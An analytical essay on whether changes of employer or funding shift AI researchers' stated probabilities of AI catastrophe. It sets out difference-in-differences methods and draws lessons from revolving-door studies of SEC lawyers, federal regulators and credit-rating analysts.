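# Career moves and funding changes as natural experiments on researchers' AI risk views

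## What comparing one researcher's risk claims before and after a move can show

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often say publicly how likely they think a catastrophe is. Some work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others live on university salaries or philanthropic grants. Critics argue that the money shapes the estimates, though they disagree about the direction. One way to test this is to take a researcher whose employer, funder or ownership stake changes (a "mover") and compare their claims before and after the change. Such a change is called a natural experiment because the investigator treats it as an experimental treatment without having arranged it. Finance scholars have used this method to study government lawyers who later joined private law firms and credit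 analysts who went to work for firms they had rated. It is harder to apply to AI, partly because the claims being compared are opinions about an event that has not happened.

### The dispute about money

One complaint is about philanthropic funding. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, fund research and advocacy on the risk that AI destroys humanity. Early in 2024 AI Impacts, a research organisation that receives some of this funding, published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, had declined to take part because he thought many of the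 questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assume. Wojick puts the complaint more bluntly in the advocacy piece *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*: "The bigger the scare the more money you can get." *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the student publication The Stanford Review, traces donations and personal ties between the movement and two nonprofits that supported a July 2026 open letter on slowing AI. All of this concerns who funds whom, and none of it shows that anybody's estimate rose when a grant arrived. A donor who already fears extinction will look for researchers who fear it too.

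Other critics think the pressure favors reassuring claims. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists what an AI developer could lose by conceding that the product is unsafe: salary, stock options, funding, reputation, and future jobs. He compares the industry with tobacco and oil companies, and cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Yampolskiy is arguing from motive, but Bailey, in *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, reports something closer to an observation. While applying for a safety job at Google DeepMind, he promised several people that he would give away whatever the lab paid him above the salary of a less lucrative job. His interest in the job dropped almost at once, although he had no offer yet and had believed the money did not matter to him. This is one man's introspection, and it concerns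 his interest in a job rather than his estimate of a risk.

Some critics think the labs profit from alarm. John Thickstun of Cornell University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, traces the campaign to 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. He says OpenAI explicitly calls its technology dangerous while implying that it is powerful and deserves large investments and a privileged regulatory status. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* adds that OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous and later released it, and that the only result was more curiosity about the company. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same case about extinction warnings. The timing of more recent warnings gives this suspicion some support. Los Angeles Times'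 *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that both companies were warning of dangers to humanity while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that experts thought they stood to gain with investors and in influence over the rules. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of this suspicion: that alarm makes the product sound impressive, that it distracts from present harms, and that it leads to rules that shut out smaller competitors. He rejects all three, on evidence discussed below.

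The claim about lab pay and the claim about advertising contradict each other when applied to the same employee. A critic who can switch between them can explain any statement, by saying that a calm researcher has sold out or that a worried one is drumming up investment. So it helps to set out each claim's predictions before looking at cases. In the table, a plus sign means that the person's stated risk rises relative to that of similar researchers who did not move, a minus sign means that it falls relative to theirs, and zero means no difference.

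| Hypothesis | Joining a lab | Leaving a lab | Gaining a philanthropic grant | Losing a grant | Founding an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic money rewards alarm | 0 (− if the person gives up a grant) | 0 (+ if a grant follows) | + | − | 0 (− if the person gives up a grant) |
| Lab pay and equity reward reassurance | − | + | 0 | 0 | − |
| Alarm advertises the product | + | − | 0 | 0 | + |
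| Money selects people but does not change them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grants give the cleanest test of the claim about philanthropy. A move from a philanthropic foundation to a lab is a poor test, because either losing the foundation's money or gaining the lab's could explain a fall in the researcher's risk estimate. A professor on a state salary who joins a lab would be more informative. Even then, an unchanged risk estimate would be ambiguous, since the lab's pay could push it down while the wish to impress investors pushes it up.

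Rank and shareholdings also complicate predictions about which way a researcher's claims will shift. Advertising is a plausible motive for a chief executive whose words reach investors, but much less plausible for a junior engineer. Someone who leaves a lab but keeps shares in it still has a financial interest in it, so the predicted reversal may not come until they no longer hold the shares.

### What the number means

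The usual measure of a researcher's alarm is P(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual figures from effectively zero to near certainty and gives reasons not to compare them directly. Many experts name no time frame, and "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe. The answers also depend heavily on each person's assumptions about AI development and how institutions will respond.

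*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) shows how much one person's risk estimate can depend on how they read the question. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. The second question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. One respondent answered 50% but said the figure was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56%, or about 38% if the wording was taken literally. Their estimates differed by 35 and 18 percentage points between readings, without any change in their jobs or views.

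Two interviewers, one before a career move and one after, could easily produce gaps of that size by asking slightly different questions. The two statements are therefore usable only if they cover the same outcome, time horizon and conditions, or if the speaker at least defines what they mean each time. If a researcher never gives a number, comparing their wording can show at most the direction of a change.

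### Selection against influence

Bensinger also asked respondents for their affiliation, which allows a comparison between employers at one date. On the second question the MIRI respondents averaged 0.8 and the OpenAI respondents about 0.21. It is tempting to read this as the effect of working at a company. But people who think AI will probably go badly may prefer to work at MIRI, and MIRI may prefer to hire them. This is selection, meaning who takes the job. Influence is what the job then does to the person. At a single date the two add up to one figure:

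gap between employers = difference in the views people brought with them + effect of the job

That is one equation with two unknowns. A gap of −20 points between lab staff and outsiders fits selection of −20 and no influence. It fits no selection and influence of −20 equally well, and also the case where labs attract people who are 10 points more worried than average and then lower their stated risk by 30. (These particular figures have a further problem. Only about 38% of recipients replied, five of them from MIRI, and Bensinger himself warned that people's views may have affected whether they answered.)

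Departures also create gaps between average estimates. If a lab has ten researchers, five who put the risk at 10% and five who put it at 30%, the average is 20%. If four of those who said 30% resign, the average among the remaining researchers falls to about 13%, although no one has changed their estimate.

The same arithmetic weakens one of the best-known replies to the cynics. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. This is good evidence that concern about AI does not depend on owning shares in an AI company. It is little evidence of how a lab job affects a person's views, because the averages could also be equal if labs hired unusually worried people and then calmed them down. Groups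 can also differ for reasons unrelated to pay. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) connects the disagreement to how familiar experts are with the basic concepts of AI safety.

A within-person comparison, which compares one person's statements at different times, controls for whatever stays constant about that person, such as temperament, training, philosophical outlook and, if it hasn't changed, their own definition of doom. Alexander's second reply uses this kind of comparison. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the risk that superintelligence destroys humanity in a recorded debate in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in the technology industry. This rules out the idea that he invented the worry to sell a product, but it doesn't show whether founding a company made his warnings stronger or weaker than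 they would otherwise have been. The 2017 interview that Alexander also quotes is weaker evidence because Amodei was already an OpenAI employee. Measuring how much a move changed someone's claims requires knowing how the claims of comparable people changed over the same years.

### The model

The standard way to bring those people in is difference-in-differences: the change among movers minus the change in a comparison group of similar researchers who did not move. In regression form,

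y(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + b*Post(i,t) + e(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the risk that person i states in period t. The term a(i) is person i's fixed level, which is high for a habitual pessimist and low for an optimist. The term g(t) is whatever shifts everyone's claims in period t, such as a striking new model. Post(i,t) equals 1 for a mover after the move and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the quantity of interest, the average effect of the move on those who moved. The term e(i,t) is everything else that affects person i's claim in period t.

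Subtracting a person's earlier claim from their later one cancels a(i). A mover's change is then g(2) − g(1) + b plus the change in that person's e, and a non-mover's change is g(2) − g(1) plus the change in their e. Subtracting the non-mover's change from the mover's cancels g and leaves b plus any difference between their changes in e.

That leftover difference has to be zero on average, which is the parallel-trends assumption. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write it as

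E[Y(2) − Y(1) without the move, for movers] = E[Y(2) − Y(1) without the move, for non-movers]

The assumption is that, had the movers stayed where they were, their average claim would have changed by as much as that of the people who did stay. No one can observe what the movers would have claimed had they stayed. The assumption allows movers to start from a different level, which a(i) absorbs, but not to be on a different path, and a researcher whose worry has been growing for a year is especially likely to resign. Several dated statements from before the move could show whether the paths had already separated, but Roth and colleagues caution that such checks often have little power to detect a violation.

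The comparison also assumes that the move has no effect before it happens. Bailey noticed the pull of a lab salary while he was still an applicant, so a "before" statement from the application period may already reflect part of the effect. If a job lowers someone's claim by 6 points in total, but 2 of those points come before the "before" statement, the comparison will show a drop of only 4.

The comparison also requires that one person's move not affect other people's claims. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to superintelligence, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Any plausible comparison group for Coxon read those posts. If the posts made other researchers' risk claims stronger, subtracting the change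 in their claims understates the effect of leaving on his.

Researchers also move in different years. Roth and colleagues show that the ordinary regression then compares some recent movers with people who moved earlier, and that if the effect of moving differs between people, the estimate can have the opposite sign to every individual effect. The remedy is to compare movers only with people who have not moved yet, but this shrinks an already small comparison group.

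### Two people and two scales

In an invented example, one researcher's risk estimate is 10% before joining a lab and 20% afterwards, while the estimate of a researcher who doesn't move goes from 5% to 10% over the same period. The mover's estimate rose by 10 percentage points and the non-mover's by 5, so the difference-in-differences is 5 points, and the job seems to have made the mover more alarmed.

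Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), make changes in small and large probabilities comparable. The mover's rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81 in log-odds (−2.20 to −1.39), and the non-mover's rise from 5% to 10% is 0.75 (−2.94 to −2.20). The difference is only about 0.06. (In plain ratios there is no difference, because both figures doubled.) The percentage-point and log-odds comparisons disagree because they make different guesses about where the mover would have ended up without the job. Adding the non-mover's 5 points gives 15%, and adding the non-mover's 0.75 in log-odds gives 19%. The observed 20% is 5 points above the first guess and about 1 point above the second.

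The choice of scale can also change the sign of the effect. If the mover instead goes from 40% to 48% and the non-mover's two estimates are the same as before, the effect is +3 in percentage points but −0.42 in log-odds (0.33 minus 0.75). The log-odds result suggests that the job calmed the mover.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when an investigator can ignore the choice of scale. Parallel trends hold on every scale that preserves the order of the claims essentially only if the move was as good as random, the distribution of claims would have stayed the same over time without it, or the population is a mixture of people for whom one or the other is true. AI researchers choose their jobs, and their views have changed considerably over the years, so anyone making the comparison has to pick a scale and defend it.

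A decent argument for using log-odds is that, under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, wherever they started, if they agree on how strong the evidence is. Shared news would then produce parallel trends in log-odds but not in percentage points. But that agreement is a big assumption in this field, where people draw opposite lessons from the same model. Log-odds also exaggerate changes between small probabilities. A change from 0.01% to 0.1% counts for more (2.30) than a change from 10% to 50% (2.20), and an estimate of 0% has no finite value. The sensible course is to report both scales and distrust a result that appears on only one.

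### Other reasons for a change

Suppose the claims did diverge after the move, on both scales. Money is only one candidate.

News that shifted everyone's views is the easiest to deal with, because g(t) accounts for it. Field writes that views change so fast that survey results a few years old may no longer hold, and that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how his participants perceived AI progress. A before-and-after comparison that spans such an event and has no comparison group will attribute the effect of the news to the job change. The comparison group must have received the same news at the same time, however, and lab staff see some of it months early.

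A researcher who joins a lab sees unreleased models, internal tests and accidents that outsiders hear about late or never, and this information can reasonably make them more or less worried. If it explains the change in their claims, outsiders' claims should move toward theirs once the lab publishes it.

Persuasion by colleagues is harder to separate from the influence of pay, because a new job brings both. Someone who spends every day with people who think the problem is soluble hears their best arguments, and may find them convincing regardless of pay. Cases where a researcher gets the colleagues without the salary could separate the two, such as a visiting researcher paid by another institution. If the change in views varied with the size of a researcher's shareholding, that would suggest money was the influence.

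A speech filter is anything that makes public statements differ from private beliefs, such as a contract, a communications review or social pressure. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that a set of interviews about existential risk came mostly from former lab employees, because current ones face cultural pressure not to talk and sometimes lack permission. He takes this as proof against the marketing theory, since a company that wanted the message out would not silence its own staff. That inference is weaker than he suggests, because a firm can be happy for its chief executive to speak publicly of catastrophe and still prefer that its engineers keep quiet. The filter is also incomplete, since two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, as ETV Bharat reported, and The Stanford Review counts 1,300 lab employees among the signatories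 of the July letter. Speech filters complicate the before-and-after comparison because they predict the same pattern as lab pay does, with researchers quieter after joining a lab and louder after leaving, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

Finally, a change of view may cause the move, which is called reverse causation. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because, as Mowshowitz quotes him, he thought AI was already progressing too fast and his team was working on chips to speed it up. By his own account, his opinion led him to resign. Anyone who compared his later statements with those from his early years at Google would find more concern about AI, but would be wrong to conclude that leaving caused it. Nearly all resignations in protest have this problem. It is much less of a problem when a grant ends because the funder collapsed, since the recipient's opinions had no part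 in that. If a change of view appears in a researcher's writing well before the move, the new job can't have caused it, although the hope of getting that job may have contributed.

Even a clean estimate of b does not show which of the two claims was accurate, because a researcher can be influenced by funding and still be correct. Suppose a researcher on a philanthropic grant puts P(doom) at 30%, joins a lab, and a year later puts it at 10%, while similar researchers who stayed on grants have not changed their estimates. A reader who thinks 30% was about right will conclude that the lab salary lowered the estimate. A reader who thinks 10% is right can conclude from the same evidence that the grant had been inflating the estimate until the researcher moved. Analysts can judge bond ratings by waiting to see which issuers default, but nobody can yet check P(doom) estimates against outcomes.

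## SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, sues companies that falsify their accounts. Its lawyers can earn much more at the private firms that defend such companies, and many eventually go there. This is an example of the revolving door, the movement of people between bodies that judge an industry and firms in that industry. SEC lawyers may go easy on companies before they leave, with the next job in mind. If they do, the prospect of the move distorts their behaviour during the period that a before-and-after comparison uses as its baseline.

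deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested this worry on 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation from 1990 to 2007. (The study came out in the Journal of Accounting and Economics in 2015.) When they stopped collecting data in July 2011, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 37 had left for other kinds of employer, and 103 had joined private law firms. The authors call these 103 "revolvers".

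### Why a future job could make a lawyer tougher

Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, law firms hire SEC lawyers for their influence over former colleagues, or to reward them for lenient treatment. A lawyer who wants such a job would then have a reason to ask for small penalties and to spend time networking instead of working on cases.

The human-capital hypothesis holds instead that law firms hire SEC lawyers because they know how the agency builds a case and can use that knowledge to defend companies in trouble with it. A lawyer can best prove that knowledge by building strong cases, so the hope of joining a firm makes the lawyer tougher. In one version, which the economist Yeon-Koo Che modelled in 1995, the lawyer doesn't have to learn anything useful at the agency. Employers can't see ability directly, so they judge it by results, and people who hope to leave work harder to get them.

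Both hypotheses imply a bigger effect when the new employer has more use for SEC experience. To measure this, deHaan and colleagues counted how often each law firm appears as a defender in their sample. William Baker, for example, spent 15 years at the SEC and then joined Latham & Watkins, which appears six times, so he scores 6. Lawyers who stayed at the SEC or joined a firm that never appears score 0.

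### Damages, criminal charges and chief executives

The authors needed a measure of toughness. They rejected the obvious one, winning, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, and a settlement can mean that either side gave in. They used three others:

- the damages the SEC collected (nothing in about a quarter of the observations, with a median of $84,000 and a mean of $5.8 million);
- whether a criminal case accompanied the civil one, which an SEC lawyer can bring about by referring the matter to the Department of Justice;
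- whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. This takes more proof, provokes a harder fight, and risks offending people who could hurt the lawyer's career.

Most cases had more than one SEC lawyer, so the unit of analysis is one lawyer on one case, which gives 666 observations. The raw figures for the two yes-or-no outcomes look like this (the last two rows are subsets of the second):

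| What the lawyer did later | Observations | Criminal case | Chief executive charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed, or left for something other than a law firm | 478 | 42% | 52% |
| Joined any law firm | 188 | 51% | 60% |
| Joined a law firm scoring 2 or more | 59 | 56% | 73% |
| Joined a law firm scoring 4 or more | 33 | 63% | 82% |

Nothing here looks like leniency, though the gaps could come from the cases and not from the lawyers. Revolvers tended to work on smaller companies whose share prices had fallen further when the misconduct came out. The authors therefore ran regressions of roughly this form:

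outcome = b*log(score of later employer) + company + severity of case + lawyer + year + error

A positive b supports the human capital explanation, and a negative b supports the rent seeking explanation. The company terms include size and profitability. Severity includes the length of the violation, the fall in the share price and the press coverage. The lawyer terms are whether the lawyer attended an elite law school and how many SEC cases they had worked on. For yes-or-no outcomes, the left-hand side is the log-odds of a yes. The authors also ran every regression with an indicator for joining any law firm in place of the score.

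Revolvers as a group were no more or less likely than their colleagues to have a criminal case alongside their own or to charge the chief executive. But they collected about 56% more in cases where the SEC collected anything, if one converts the coefficient from logs.

The type of law firm mattered more. deHaan and colleagues report that moving from the median score among revolvers to the 75th percentile (from 1 to 2) was associated with 28% higher damages in cases that had any, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charging the chief executive. The 28% is probably too high. The regression uses the log of the score, which rises by less than one unit when the score goes from 1 to 2, so the coefficient implies an increase of between 12% and 21%, depending on how the log handles scores of zero. The result for chief executives is significant only at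 the 10% level. Still, all three estimates are in the direction that the human capital hypothesis predicts.

### Effort or ability

The selection problem arises here too, because able lawyers may get both tough results and the best job offers without anyone changing their effort. To address this, the authors estimated each lawyer's probability of leaving the SEC from education, experience, location and record, and added it to the regressions as a control. The coefficients on the later employer's score stayed positive and statistically significant, two of the three at the 10% level and the third at 5%. The authors also argue that if ability explained everything, all the lawyers good enough to leave should have a tough record, but only those who joined law firms specializing in SEC work did.

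That argument isn't decisive, because specialist firms may be better at picking strong litigators. The authors replaced the score with the law firm's prestige ranking in a robustness check and got similar results for criminal cases and chief executives. They read this as more support for human capital, but the results would look the same if prestigious firms hired the best people. The authors also say the distinction hardly matters for policy, since the SEC gets aggressive prosecutors either way, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the prospect of a job changes what a person does.

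A within-person comparison would help, and deHaan and colleagues tried one. Only 15 revolvers had cases both in their last year at the SEC and earlier, 54 observations in all. These lawyers charged the chief executive in 75% of their earlier cases and in 58% of their last-year cases, while criminal cases went the other way, from 39% to 62%. Neither change is statistically significant. Treating the observations as independent, which is generous, the 95% interval for the change in chief-executive charges runs from a fall of about 42 percentage points to a rise of about 8. A sample that small could hide a large effect in either direction. (In the full sample, revolvers were significantly less likely to charge chief executives in their last year. The authors point out that both hypotheses can explain this, because a case that ends after the job offer comes too late to impress anybody.)

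### Washington, and firms full of former SEC lawyers

The authors looked for leniency where the temptation should be strongest, and found some evidence of it in two places.

Lawyers in Washington work near the agency's senior officials, so a law firm might value them more for their connections. The link between joining a specialist firm and bringing criminal cases was significantly weaker among them than among lawyers elsewhere. The coefficient is 0.89 for lawyers outside Washington, and the Washington adjustment of −0.93 roughly cancels it, so Washington lawyers who later joined specialist firms were about as likely as their Washington colleagues to have a criminal case. This lack of extra toughness is weaker evidence than actual leniency would be, and the difference between Washington and elsewhere did not appear for damages or for charges against chief executives.

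The second exception is that the SEC collected lower damages when the defending law firms had hired more former SEC lawyers, though criminal cases and charges against chief executives were no rarer. Serving SEC lawyers may go easy on former colleagues, or former SEC lawyers may be good at negotiating with the SEC. In either case, the effect comes after the lawyers have moved to private firms, so it is little evidence of how they behaved while at the SEC.

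Several other checks found no consistent pattern. Younger lawyers, who have more career ahead of them, did not differ from older ones. No lawyer in the sample joined a firm they had litigated against. The authors could trace jobs before the SEC for 195 observations, and lawyers who had come from private law firms were no softer or harsher than the rest.

### What the critics said

Alongside the study, the journal printed a reply by Hayes (2015), *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*. Hayes examined the study's two central measures, revolving-door incentives and regulatory oversight, and called the work interesting and creative, but thought its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions."

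Both measures have weaknesses. The incentive measure records where a lawyer ended up, while the hypotheses are about what the lawyer hoped for, so someone who spent years courting law firms and never got an offer counts as having no incentive. On oversight, the SEC may forgo damages to spare shareholders who were themselves the victims, so a small penalty doesn't necessarily mean the lawyer was lax. With an average of 2.35 lawyers on a case, it is also unclear whose toughness the outcome reflects. Hayes's verdict seems too harsh for the narrow claim that these lawyers were not, on average, soft in court, but about right for the stronger claim that future jobs made them tougher.

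In *Dangerous Liaisons*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) criticises the scope of an academic study that it does not name but whose description fits this one. POGO objects that the academics examined "only a sliver of the SEC’s work" and left out the regulation of Wall Street, exemptions for particular companies, cases from the financial crisis, and investigations that the agency dropped without charges. POGO found that more than 400 former SEC employees filed almost 2,000 notices between 2001 and 2010 that they planned to represent someone before the agency. These figures show how much opportunity there is for influence, but not how often anyone used it.

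deHaan and colleagues concede most of this. They could study only accounting cases, roughly a third of the SEC's civil cases, and only after the agency had filed charges. They had no data on administrative proceedings, on senior officials or on rule-making. The dropped investigations are the most serious gap, since a lawyer who wanted to do a future employer's client a favour would do better to have the case closed quietly than to lose it in public. The authors tried an indirect test, on the reasoning that the SEC can hardly ignore a heavily publicised scandal, so leniency there would have to show up in the penalties. It didn't. But this tells us little about the unpublicised cases.

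### Favours before a move and advantages after it

A later study, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), traced the careers since college of roughly 500 people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. (Its data section gives 1,338 regulators, which may be a count of regulator-years.) About 69% of the agency heads had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% did afterwards. The average head switched sectors 2.5 times over a career.

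Duchin and Wang call someone a revolving-door regulator if they spent more than six months in the private sector both before and after running the agency. Comparing heads of the same agency and controlling for the year, they found that agencies under revolving-door regulators took 53% more enforcement actions a year and imposed penalties 486% higher in dollars. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agency heads are lenient in order to get a future job. But they do not show that job prospects caused the strictness, because the comparison is between different people. Duchin and Wang also credited each penalty to whoever was in charge on the day the agency imposed it, even if a predecessor had started the case.

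Revolving-door heads also oversaw more complicated rules. Duchin and Wang suggest a less flattering motive here, which is that people who write complicated rules can later charge companies to explain them.

Their literature review includes a result that counts against the optimistic reading. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found in 2022 that SEC attorneys filed more enforcement actions once they became subject to stricter limits on their later employment. If the hope of a private job made lawyers tougher, making that job harder to take should have made them softer. The study's design is also attractive because the incentive changes while the attorney stays at the SEC.

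Full career histories still don't show when a company benefited. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, approached that question with an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each year around an event. They examined the work histories of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one such person who had previously worked at one of 187 federal agencies. A 2021 draft, with a larger and rougher sample, sets out the model:

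Y(i,a,t) = sum over e of b(e)*1[E = e] + (firm-agency effect) + (agency-year effect) + (firm-year effect) + controls + error

Y might be whether agency a fined firm i in year t, or whether it gave the firm a contract. E is the number of years since the firm appointed someone from that agency, so b(−1) is the effect in the year before the appointment and b(1) is the effect in the year after. The firm-agency effect accounts for anything constant about the pair, such as the firm's headquarters being near the agency's offices. The agency-year effect accounts for an agency becoming stricter with all firms, and the firm-year effect accounts for a firm having a bad year with every regulator. The b coefficients therefore measure changes in how one agency treats one firm.

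The timing of any benefit to the firm distinguishes the explanations. A regulator who trades favours for a job must deliver them while in office, so the firm should get fewer fines or more contracts in the years before it hires the regulator. Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official, went to prison for inflating the price of a fleet of aircraft the Air Force planned to lease from Boeing, which later hired her. If firms hire regulators for what they know, any benefit should come after the regulator joins and fade once they leave.

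In the draft, Emery and Faccio found no general sign of favours in the two years before an appointment, as fines did not fall and contracts did not rise. In the year of the appointment, the firm's chance of a fine from that agency was 1.8 percentage points above normal, compared with an average of 0.1%. Contracts became more common in the year after the appointment and less common after the former regulator left the firm. As a check, Emery and Faccio looked at executives who had left government more than three years before joining the firm, and found neither the jump in fines nor the later gain in contracts.

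The exception was moves in the year after a presidential election. In the year before those moves, fines were abnormally low and contracts abnormally frequent. Presidential appointees can expect to lose their posts when the White House changes hands, so they have a particular reason to look for work before an election. Emery and Faccio call the election evidence only suggestive. They also admit that many people in the sample may have had too little power to do favours, in which case the average result would understate any favours done by those who had enough.

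The published version kept the draft's finding about contracts after an appointment but reversed a related one. In the draft, contracts signed after an appointment were less likely to be renegotiated at a higher price, which the authors took as a sign of good work. In the published abstract, the less complex contracts are more likely to be renegotiated, at extra cost to the government. The authors summarized the research in ProMarket under the headline *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025). An event study can show that a gain came after the move without showing whether the firm earned it.

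### Baselines for AI researchers

These studies give reason to doubt what researchers say about AI risk while they hope to join a frontier lab, but they don't show which way to correct for the bias. A before-and-after comparison will understate a fall in stated risk if the researcher softened their claims while applying, and overstate it if they exaggerated them. Suppose a researcher whose settled P(doom) is 20% says 30% while seeking a job on a lab's safety team, hoping that alarming work will get them noticed, then returns to 20% once hired. If similar researchers' estimates don't change, the comparison finds a fall of 10 points. A critic may conclude that the lab bought the researcher's silence, although they have only returned to their original estimate.

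Applicants' incentive to exaggerate like this depends on what the employer values. A law firm can use a prosecutor's toughness because its clients have to face tough prosecutors. An AI lab can use someone who finds dangerous flaws in its models, but has much less use for someone's high P(doom). The human-capital effect should therefore be easier to find in technical criticism of AI systems than in stated probabilities. Rent seeking doesn't depend on technical skill, since an applicant can soften a risk estimate without any.

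The timing of hires can also mislead. Fines jump in the year of an appointment, which suggests that firms hire from an agency when it is giving them trouble. If labs likewise recruit critics when criticism is at its peak, the criticism will tend to decline after the hire even if the job influenced no one.

The obvious remedy is to take the baseline from before the person could have had the job in mind, and to treat statements from the application period separately. Outsiders rarely know when that period began. The SEC study used a lawyer's last year at the agency, and Emery and Faccio looked back two years, but someone may have wanted a lab job for much longer before getting one. Researchers who applied and were turned down would make a good comparison group because they also wanted the job, but few people disclose a rejection.

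The SEC design also has the advantage of using only what people did before they moved, sorted by where they later went. Applied to AI, it would compare the earlier statements of outside researchers who later joined labs with those of researchers who never did. Labs' restrictions on what their staff can say would not affect this comparison. But, as with the lawyers, it could not separate the effect of hoping for a job from differences between the people labs hire and the people they don't.

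## Credit rating analysts hired by the firms they had rated

The SEC studies could not establish whether a tough lawyer was right to be tough, because nobody knows how large a penalty an accused company deserved. Credit ratings are easier to check. Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Two or three agencies often grade the same borrower, so their ratings can be compared with each other and with whether the borrower later repays. Agency analysts also leave for firms they have rated, often for much higher pay.

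### Measuring favour with a second agency

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied companies that hired the analysts who had been rating their bonds. They found these moves through disclosures required by the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, which makes agencies tell the SEC when an analyst takes a job at a company the analyst had helped rate. An early count of the filings, in The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy*, found only 82 analysts from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from S&P since January 2006. The filings omit names, so the Sunlight Foundation, in *Moody's has most employees leaving through revolving door* (2011), had to use press reports to match one entry to a person who had left Moody's for the investment bank Lazard.

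An agency's own ratings can't show whether it was lenient. Moody's outlook for Lazard worsened from positive in 2005 to stable in 2008 and negative in 2009. That looks like the opposite of favouritism, but those were bad years for banks, and the figures don't show what an analyst with no connection to Lazard would have decided. A second agency's rating of the same company gives an estimate of that. The method goes like this:

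1. Find an analyst who left an agency for a company they had rated.
2. Turn the letter grades into numbers, so that one step on the scale, such as from A− to A, counts as one notch.
3. At each date before the move, subtract the other agency's rating of the company from the rating by the analyst's agency.
4. Compare the gap just before the move with the gap earlier on.

If higher numbers mean better ratings, then

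inflation = [R(own, late) − R(other, late)] − [R(own, early) − R(other, early)]

Suppose two agencies give a company an A rating, and its profits then collapse. An analyst at one agency, who is about to join the company, cuts the rating one notch to A−, while the other agency cuts it two notches to BBB+. The analyst has downgraded their future employer, but the gap between the two ratings has still grown from zero to one notch in the company's favor.

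This difference-in-differences design uses the other agency as the comparison group, which removes the effects of public news about the company and of any permanent difference in strictness between the agencies.

Cornaggia and colleagues found that the departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left. The average inflation was between 0.18 and 0.23 notches, according to a survey of revolving-door research by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Agencies change ratings in whole notches, so this is roughly the average that would result if one hiring company in five got an extra notch and the other four got none, and no single case could have revealed it. By comparison, Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Indian agencies by Baghai and Becker, in which agencies that sold a borrower other services rated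 it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. The figure for departing analysts may understate how far their own judgment shifted, because at Moody's, at least, the lead analyst only proposes a rating and a committee decides.

The study also examined the other companies that the same analysts rated. If the analysts had become lenient with everyone, or their agency had relaxed its standards, those ratings should have risen too, but there was no evidence that they did.

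Cornaggia and colleagues compared the analysts' ratings with market-based measures of the companies' credit quality and found that the ratings became less informative. This counts against an honest explanation for the higher ratings, that an analyst who follows a company closely may learn something good about it that the other agency has missed. Such knowledge would both raise the rating and make the company a more attractive place to work, but it should also have made the analyst's ratings more informative.

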